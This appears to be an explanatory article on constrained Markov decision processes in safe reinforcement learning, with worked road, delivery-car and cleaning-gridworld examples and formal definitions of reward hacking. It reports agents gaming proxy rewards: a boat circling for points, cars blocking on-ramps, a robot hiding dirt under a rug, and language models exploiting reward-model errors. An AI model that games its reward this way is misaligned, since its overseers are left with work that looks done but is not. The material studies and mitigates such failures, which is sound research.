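# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning, and their link to reward hacking

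## Markov decision processes, cost limits and reward hacking

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making over time in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. Engineers first used CMDPs to manage roads and communication networks. Researchers later used them to specify safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. CMDPs are also relevant to reward hacking, a well-known failure of reinforcement learning in which a program scores highly in a way its designers did not intend or want. If breaking a rule earns more reward than keeping it, the behaviour with the highest reward breaks the rule, and one remedy is to set a separate limit on rule-breaking.

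### States, actions and reward

The Markov decision process (MDP), the model without constraints, dates from operations research in the 1950s. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. To illustrate each symbol, suppose a highway agency looks after one stretch of road and inspects it once a year.

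- $S$ is the set of states. The road is either good or bad.
- $A$ is the set of actions. When the road is bad, the agency can resurface it or leave it alone. When the road is good, there is nothing to decide.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A good road turns bad by the next inspection with probability 1/3. A bad road stays bad if the agency leaves it, and is good a year later if the agency resurfaces it.
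- $r(s, a)$ is the reward. Resurfacing earns −1 and everything else earns 0, so this reward measures only money.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward $t$ years away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Here $\gamma = 0.9$.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $P$, that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

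A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted total of reward that it collects:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the policy earns at step $t$. The average runs over the chance events in the environment, the policy's own randomness and the starting state. (The road starts out good.) Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest $J_r$. For the road the answer is immediate and not very satisfactory: never resurface. That policy spends nothing, no policy can spend less, and the road soon turns bad and stays that way.

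### Adding a cost and a limit

The agency could respond by tinkering with the reward. A CMDP offers another way, which is to measure the neglected thing separately. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 in every year the road is bad and 0 otherwise, and define $J_c(\pi)$ exactly like $J_r(\pi)$, with $c$ in place of $r$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, a number that a person chooses. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy then has to meet them all. The vocabulary takes some getting used to here, because the money sits in the reward and the "cost" is years of bad road. In a CMDP, cost means whatever is under the limit.

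With $\gamma = 0.9$ the yearly weights add up to 10, so $J_c$ cannot exceed 10. Never resurfacing gives $J_c = 7.5$. Resurfacing at every opportunity gives about 2.3 and spends about 2.3 units of money. If the agency sets $d = 3$, the cheapest feasible policy resurfaces a bad road with probability 2/3, which brings $J_c$ to exactly 3 and spends 2 units. If the agency sets $d = 2$, no policy is feasible.

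Arizona used a model of this sort to plan highway maintenance. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes how the system chose maintenance policies for each mile of a 7,400-mile network, and reports that it saved 14 million dollars in its first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the same system, it modelled pavement wear from traffic and weather as a Markov process and minimised total spending while keeping the roads to specified standards.

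The standard reference for the theory is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that optimises one and keeps the others within bounds. These examples come from communication networks. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that ATM, a technology for carrying voice, video and data over one network, let users contract for guaranteed bounds on delay and loss, provided their own traffic kept to the agreed terms. Such a guarantee already sets a limit, so nobody has to decide how much throughput a lost packet is worth.

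Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that must avoid harm while they learn or once they are in use, adopted the framework for a similar reason. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the field's standard formalism. They argued that what an agent should achieve and what it must avoid are separate specifications. A designer who combines both into one reward has to pick a penalty for dangerous behaviour, but cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. The highway agency likewise knows that it wants at most 3 discounted years of bad road, but it cannot tell from that limit what fine per bad year would achieve it.

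Ray and colleagues gave further reasons to prefer a limit to a fixed penalty. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer, and a limit can mark that point where a penalty cannot. A cost function may also carry over between tasks. For example, one that counts blows to humans is relevant whatever the robot is building. They also wrote that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, and that constraints solve this problem too. That last claim needs qualifying, as they acknowledge, because the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how a learner can stay acceptable while it is still exploring.

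### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

When the model is small and $P$ is known, a CMDP has an exact solution. The obvious approach is to search over policies directly, and it runs into awkward algebra. If the agency resurfaces a bad road with probability $p$, the expected cost works out as

$$J_c = \frac{3}{0.4 + 0.9\,p},$$

which is a curve in $p$ even for a problem this tiny. With thousands of states the dependence is far worse, because changing the policy in one state changes how often the agent visits all the others.

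The way round this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(q_0 + \gamma\, q_1 + \gamma^2 q_2 + \cdots\bigr),$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. For the policy that resurfaces with probability 2/3, the shares are 0.7 for a good road, 0.2 for a bad road that the agency resurfaces, and 0.1 for a bad road that it leaves. Return and cost are now plain weighted sums, as Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, derives:

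$$J_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

For the road, $J_c = 10 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 3$ and $J_r = 10 \times 0.2 \times (-1) = -2$, as before. (Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Given how they define $x$, it has to be there, or else $d$ needs rescaling.)

Not every set of shares is possible. The agency cannot decide to spend 100% of its time with a good road, because good roads wear out. The possible shares are the non-negative ones that satisfy one balance equation for each state:

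$$x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{u,b} P(s \mid u,b)\, x(u,b).$$

Here $x(s)$ is the total share of time in state $s$ over all actions, and $\rho$ is the probability distribution of the starting state. The sum runs over every state $u$ and action $b$ that could come one step earlier. The right side adds the share of time from starting in $s$ to the share from arriving there after a step. For the good road, the starting term is $0.1 \times 1$ and the arrivals are $0.9 \times (\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2) = 0.6$, which add up to the required 0.7.

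The objective, the cost limit and the balance equations are all linear in $x$, so maximising the objective is a linear programme, which fast and reliable algorithms have been able to solve for decades. The policy then follows from the best $x$ by division: $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. For resurfacing a bad road, this gives $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$, the same probability as earlier.

This analysis also shows that an optimal policy for a CMDP never needs to remember the past, so a fixed table of probabilities is enough. However, the policy may need to randomise, as the road policy does, and the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Randomising is sometimes hard to defend to the people affected, and Szepesvári considers what happens if a designer rules it out. The problem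 then becomes much harder, because even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual update

A linear programme needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. A robot with a camera has neither a list of its states nor a formula for what happens next. Most of the learning algorithms for CMDPs therefore go through the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

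$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian multiplies this excess by the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the penalty per unit of excess cost.

The original problem is equivalent to choosing $\pi$ to maximize $L$ when an opponent then chooses $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without bound and drive $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore a feasible policy with the highest return.

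For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $L$ amounts to solving an ordinary, unconstrained MDP with reward $r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that this is useful in practice because any existing method for unconstrained problems can solve this MDP while a second process adjusts $\lambda$ in parallel.

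That parallel adjustment gives the primal-dual method, which alternates between two steps. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, a paper on teams of robots that share one safety constraint, write out the usual form. In the policy step, the algorithm holds $\lambda$ still and nudges the policy in the direction that increases $L$. In the price step, it holds the policy still and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr).$$

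The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. When cost is over the limit, the overshoot is positive and the multiplier rises. When cost is under the limit, the multiplier falls, and training gives more weight to reward again. The maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost.

In the road example, suppose that $\eta = 0.05$, the price starts at 0, and each policy step goes all the way to the best policy at the current price. At first bad road carries no penalty, so the agency never resurfaces, $J_c$ is 7.5, and the price rises by $0.05 \times 4.5$ to 0.225. That is still too low to change the best policy, so the price rises again to 0.45. Now resurfacing every time is the better policy. $J_c$ drops to about 2.3, which is under the limit, and the price falls to roughly 0.415.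 These steps don't show whether the updates ever settle on the right policy. Real algorithms take much smaller policy steps, and they estimate $J_c$ from a sample of recent runs because they can't compute it exactly. Zheng and colleagues call the textbook update an idealised template for this reason, and add that practical versions may also change the objective, the optimiser or the schedule of the updates.

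### Reward hacking

Everything so far takes the reward as given. In practice, the reward is usually a proxy that designers can measure and optimise in place of the true objective, which is what they want. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent scores higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective.

The best-known case of reward hacking is described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared.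 Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, ran into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race.

The learning algorithm in this story worked as it should. Circling was the better policy for the reward that the agent had, and a stronger optimiser would have had no reason to leave the lagoon. Rewarding the true objective directly, in this case finishing, often fails too. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that the true objective can be so rare an event that an agent learning by trial and error almost never meets it, or too hard to state precisely. When a proxy goes wrong, they write, researchers typically revise it, rethink the task, or look for additional constraints that rule out the exploit.

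A CMDP is a natural way to express those additional constraints. In the boat race, $c$ could count the time spent going the wrong way, and a low enough limit would make the circling infeasible, however high its score. But somebody has to think of that cost function. Ray and colleagues report that the main criticism of the approach is that designers can get cost functions wrong just as they get rewards wrong, so constraints only move the problem. They replied in 2019 that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too, and conjectured that prohibitions would be easier to learn and reuse if they were specified separately from the task.

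### Learning the reward from people

Language models are the most prominent case of a reward learned from human data, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the prompt $x$ as the state, and the whole answer $y$ as a single action that ends the episode. Training then maximises the average of $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the model's own answers, where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage.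 The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference. The penalty is needed because the reward model is itself an imperfect proxy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. The coefficient $\beta$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier fixed in advance, with distance from the reference model as the cost. Developers can also train a separate cost model on human judgements of how harmful an answer is, and limit its average score.

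## A delivery car paid per trip: why the highest-reward policy breaks the rule

The main example in OpenAI's blog post *Safety Gym* (2019) is a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. OpenAI reports seeing similar behavior in unconstrained agents. In a CMDP, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the fine becomes the Lagrange multiplier.

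The post gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the car earns 10 for each parcel-delivery trip and picks one of two driving styles each morning.

| | Careful day | Reckless day |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 4 | 6 |
| Pay | 40 | 60 |
| Expected collisions | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Pay minus fines, at 30 per collision | 39.7 | 45 |
| Pay minus fines, at 50 per collision | 39.5 | 35 |

With a fine of 30, the car that maximises its reward drives recklessly every day and has a collision every other day on average. With a fine of 50, careful driving earns more reward. At the break-even fine $f$, the extra pay from reckless driving equals the extra fines, so $20 = 0.49 f$ and $f$ is about 40.8.

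A fine of 50 therefore works, but the designer can only know this after finding out how much more a reckless day earns and how many more collisions it causes, and both can change. If the pay rises to 15 per trip, the break-even fine rises to about 61, and reckless driving nets more again at a fine of 50. Less obviously, the fine also becomes too low if the car gets better at driving. If practice cuts the collisions on a reckless day from 0.5 to 0.2, the break-even fine is about 105, and at a fine of 50 a reckless day nets 50, compared with 39.5 for a careful one.

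Suppose the designer replaces the fine with a limit of 0.1 collisions a day on average. If the car drives recklessly on a share $p$ of days, it averages $0.01 + 0.49p$ collisions and earns $40 + 20p$ a day. The limit allows $p$ to go up to $0.09/0.49$, or about 18% of days, which earns about 43.7 a day. The best feasible policy is a mixture, as it was for the road. The allowed share of reckless days doesn't depend on the pay per trip, so the designer doesn't have to retune anything when pay rises. Under the fine of 50, the car has a tenth as many collisions as the limit allows and earns about 3.7 less a day.

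A fixed fine can be right in principle. If a fine of 30 reflects all the harm a collision does, then reckless driving is the better policy and choosing it is not reward hacking. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest pricing everything that matters about a drive in money, and they found more existing prices than they expected. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. The case for a limit is strongest when a designer can say what collision rate is acceptable but has no trustworthy price for a collision.

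### Fines in published driving rewards

Published driving rewards suggest that researchers seldom have such a penalty. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with the return of a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crashing car scored higher.

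They then asked how much risk each reward function would tolerate. Let $G_{\text{park}}$, $G_{\text{crash}}$ and $G_{\text{arrive}}$ be the returns for staying parked, crashing halfway and arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability $p$ of arriving satisfies

$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{park}}.$$

This is the break-even calculation in reverse. It takes the fine as given and solves for the collision rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. For the delivery car with a fine of 30, a six-trip day beats staying parked until the car averages more than two collisions a day. Knox and colleagues converted their own results into kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would approve of a car that crashes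 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had tuned them by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey of the same field, still lists a manually chosen constant as the simplest collision penalty, and points out that this penalizes a low-speed bump as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed.

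A small fine may help early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a realistic fine may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small fine and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They add that the fine needed to discourage collisions generally grows with the driver's skill, as it does in the delivery car's numbers above. The primal-dual method makes such adjustments automatically.

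Finding suitable fines by search gets harder with each added rule. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the main reward's scale, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker rule alone, every penalty gave a feasible policy, and several also did well at the task. With the lava rule added, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that was both feasible and good at the task. With all three rules, none of the 343 did. The grid was coarse, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would help somewhat. They recommend costs that are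 always 0 or 1, like the one for the bad road, because the designer can then write each limit as a frequency, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time", and let the Lagrange multipliers set the penalty sizes.

### Why every reward-maximising policy is infeasible

The delivery car is an instance of a general fact about CMDPs. Let $\pi^*$ be a best feasible policy, meaning a feasible policy whose return no other feasible policy exceeds. (If a CMDP has finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, a best one exists.)

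**Claim.** If some policy $\pi'$ has $J_r(\pi') > J_r(\pi^*)$, then every policy that maximises $J_r$ is infeasible.

**Proof.** Let $\pi^\circ$ be any policy that maximises $J_r$. Then $J_r(\pi^\circ) \ge J_r(\pi') > J_r(\pi^*)$. No feasible policy has a higher return than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^\circ$ is not feasible.

The proof is this short because the result follows almost directly from the condition. If the condition fails, $\pi^*$ already has the highest return of any policy, so the limit doesn't reduce the achievable reward. If the condition holds, staying within the limit means giving up some reward, and a perfect optimiser that ignores the limit will break it.

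The reward in the claim can include a fine. With a fine of 30 per collision, the best feasible policy for the delivery car nets about 40.7 and driving recklessly every day nets 45, so the claim applies. With a fine of 50, no policy nets more than driving carefully every day, which is the best feasible policy, so the claim doesn't apply. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, makes the same point about finite penalties with a two-state counterexample.

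In a task with many steps, it helps to know which action makes the violation pay. The relevant quantity is the advantage, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. A positive advantage means that departing from the policy once, in that state, raises the expected return. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

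Advantages give the exact difference in return between any two policies. In terms of the occupancy measure $x'$ of the new policy $\pi'$, the formula is

$$J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x'(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

Take $\pi = \pi^*$, and suppose that action $a$ has a positive advantage in some state $s$ that $\pi^*$ sometimes reaches. Let $\pi'$ copy $\pi^*$ everywhere except in $s$, where it always takes $a$. In every other state the advantages average to zero, so the sum reduces to $x'(s)\,A^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, which is positive. Hence $\pi'$ beats $\pi^*$, and by the claim every reward-maximising policy is infeasible. $\pi'$ must also be infeasible, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would not be the best feasible policy. Always taking $a$ in $s$ therefore breaks the limit, which makes $a$ a violating action. Conversely, if no action in any state has a positive advantage, then by the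 formula no policy can beat $\pi^*$.

If we treat each of the delivery car's days as a single decision and leave out the fine, the best feasible policy earns an average reward of 43.7 per day. Relative to that average, a reckless day has an advantage of 16.3 and a careful day has an advantage of −3.7, so without the limit the car would drive recklessly every day.

Achiam and colleagues define an advantage for the cost in the same way as for the reward. Compared with always driving carefully, a reckless day has a reward advantage of 20 and a cost advantage of 0.49, so with a fine $f$ per collision its net advantage is $20 - 0.49f$. The break-even fine is therefore the ratio of the two advantages, $20/0.49 \approx 41$. In a realistic driving task, each shortcut has its own ratio. Running a red light on an empty road at night may save as much time as running it at noon but add far less risk,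 so making it unprofitable takes a much larger fine per collision.

### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Whether the reckless car counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. It applies to a pair of reward functions, with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, and a set $\Pi$ of policies. The pair is hackable relative to $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

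$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy return and $J_2$ is the true return, then switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If $\Pi$ contains no two policies like this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

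This example has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Once randomised policies are included, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and if two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The argument only requires that the occupancy measure can change in every direction, so it holds for any set of policies with "volume", including those within a small margin of the best proxy return. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation, and they mention constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to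 plain reward maximisation.

Under this definition, a cost limit shrinks $\Pi$, removing the always-reckless policy. However, it doesn't make the remaining policies safe in the strict sense. If some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, then so do all sufficiently similar policies, so the feasible set has volume and the theorem applies to it too. The proxy and the true reward are still hackable inside the limit unless they rank all feasible policies alike or one of them is constant there.

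The definition fits less well when the true objective is "as much pay as possible, with at most 0.1 collisions a day", because the definition compares two reward functions and this objective is not a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, formalise it as a ranking of policies. Policies that meet the limit rank above those that don't. Those that meet it are ranked by return, and those that don't are ranked by the limited quantity, with lower values ranking higher. They prove that no single reward function on states and actions reproduces this ranking, except when every policy meets the limit, when no policy gets below it, or when the reward and the limited quantity already rank policies the same way.

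For any fine, the delivery car's average net reward is a straight line in $p$, the share of reckless days, so it rises, falls or stays flat over the whole range from 0 to 1. The designer, however, prefers a higher $p$ up to 18% and a lower $p$ beyond that. With a fine of 30, net reward ranks the policies above 18% in the wrong order, and with a fine of 50, it ranks those below 18% in the wrong order.

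Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function has to rank imperfect policies correctly, not just the best one, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task. The natural way to repair the definition is to keep its first inequality and replace the second with the designer's ranking. With a fine of 30, going from 18% reckless days to 100% raises the net reward from 40.7 to 45 but moves the car from the top of the designer's ranking to the bottom, so the net reward counts as hackable under the repaired definition.

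In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the pairwise definition far too restrictive because it leaves almost no acceptable proxies. Skalse and colleagues had themselves called it "arguably too strict". Laidlaw and colleagues also want to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as the way people drive now. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises this proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

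In one test case, a few autonomous cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. After training on the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true return was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy.

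*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper on correcting proxies, links the two definitions by applying the pairwise test to just two policies, the reference policy and the one that maximises the proxy. The maximiser cannot score lower than the reference policy on the proxy, so the test only has to check whether the maximiser's true return is lower, which is nearly the criterion of Laidlaw and colleagues.

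Their comparison with a base policy carries over to a cost limit. Suppose the base policy is the delivery firm's human drivers, who keep within 0.1 collisions a day. Any infeasible policy then ranks below them. If some policy that breaks the limit earns more than the best feasible one, then by the claim proved above, every reward-maximising policy ranks below the base policy. The correlation requirement does not carry over, because it needs a true reward for each state and action, and a limit on an average doesn't provide one. For example, a limit of 0.1 collisions a day doesn't determine whether any single collision is allowed.

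Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward does not restrict it in situations the reference policy never visits. If the human drivers never run red lights, a proxy can correlate perfectly with the true reward on their driving and still give a high reward for running them. Laidlaw and colleagues address this by penalising policies whose occupancy measure strays from the reference policy's. In the traffic simulation, their best version achieved a true return of about −1,150, roughly halving the reference policy's loss. However, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, a 2026 paper whose method instead filters individual learning updates, reports that methods that keep a policy close to the reference often could not both avoid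 hacking and learn the best policy.

A cost function can cover running a red light directly, even if no human driver ever runs one. Ray and colleagues had already reported the criticism that constraints only move the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues share this criticism and extend it to the choice of weights. Lagrange multipliers can set the weights, but the designer still has to choose the constraints.

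### Reward hacking inside the feasible set

Now suppose the firm pays the car for arriving at an address, whether or not it hands over the parcel. The car can fit five trips into a careful day by skipping the handover. It then earns 50, which is more than 43.7, and its 0.01 collisions are well within the limit, but the customers get no parcels. Counting collisions more accurately or lowering the limit to 0.05 would not change this.

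Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the general point that if the reward fails to capture the true objective, an agent "can satisfy all safety constraints while still engaging in reward hacking". Singha also makes this criticism of Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from Achiam and colleagues that enforces cost limits during training but treats the reward as correct.

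The firm could pay on proof of delivery, or keep the pay as it is and add a second limit, on undelivered parcels. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction in classifying reward hacking. Designers generally have to revise a reward that is itself flawed, but when the environment leaves out restrictions that everyone took for granted, they have to enforce those restrictions. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two cases fuzzy, and the undelivered parcels could fit either. Both fixes require the firm to know about the exploit first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, says that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty for straying, but stresses that the guarantee covers only the quantity being controlled.

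Singha's own method targets reward errors that nobody has identified yet. It trains several value estimates separately and collects several human ratings of each action, then reduces the reward wherever the estimates or the ratings disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, with the largest reduction in small grid worlds, and suggests combining the method with constraints. The experiments used synthetic annotators, and the method assumes that reward errors tend to occur where estimates or ratings disagree. If every rater sees the delivery car arrive and none checks for the parcel, they will all agree on the wrong reward.

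## A cleaning robot that hides dirt: measuring the gap with a cost signal

The delivery firm can't tell from the car's pay how many parcels never reached a customer. In a small enough environment, a cost function can exactly measure this kind of gap between the reward and the intended result. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents such an environment, in which a simulated robot can either dispose of dirt or hide it under a rug.

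### The grid, the sensor and the rug

The robot moves on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. It has six actions: four moves, vacuum and cover. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, if the robot is on the bin, drops off the dirt it is carrying. The robot can carry only one unit of dirt at a time. Covering puts a rug over the dirt in the robot's cell. An episode lasts 40 steps.

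The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, including covered ones. The count excludes the bin, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt the robot drops into the bin, up to 4.

Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt ended with a sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 in true reward. The two policies get nearly the same proxy score, and covering dirt is much less work because it takes one action instead of a trip across the grid.

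Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action, on changes in the sensor reading. A small shaping bonus for approaching dirt or the bin helped it learn without changing which policy was best. After 500 episodes, this baseline robot reached a reading of 23. It had covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

For the second robot, Osei defined a cost that counts both ways of raising the reading without disposing of anything:

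$$c_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{the robot covers dirt at step } t] + \mathbb{1}[t = T \text{ and the robot is still carrying dirt}],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The training reward was

$$r_t^{\text{train}} = \Delta R_t^{\text{proxy}} + F_t - \lambda\, c_t, \qquad \lambda = 2,$$

where $\Delta R_t^{\text{proxy}}$ is the change in the sensor reading and $F_t$ is the shaping bonus. Osei calls the result a constrained agent, but $\lambda$ never changes and there is no cost limit, so this is a fixed fine like the first one in the delivery example. The final policies compare as follows.

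| | Baseline | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |

### Why proxy minus cost equals the true reward

Let the proxy total be the rise in the sensor reading over an episode, and let the true total and cost total be the sums of the true reward and the cost. Osei's main theoretical result is that for any policy, in any episode,

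$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}.$$

The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode.

| Fate of the unit | Proxy | True | Cost | Proxy − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up, never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Osei's proof lists the first three fates. The fourth is needed for completeness but adds nothing to any total. In every row, the proxy entry is the sum of the true and cost entries. The robot can hold only one unit, so at most one is undelivered at the end, and the second term of the cost counts it correctly. Summing the entries over the four units gives the identity.

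The last column shows how the penalty changes the incentives, ignoring shaping and discounting. Without the penalty, the first three fates all earn a reward of 1, and covering is the quickest. Any positive $\lambda$ makes delivering a unit of dirt worth more than covering it, but if $\lambda$ is below 1, covering it still earns more than leaving it on the floor.

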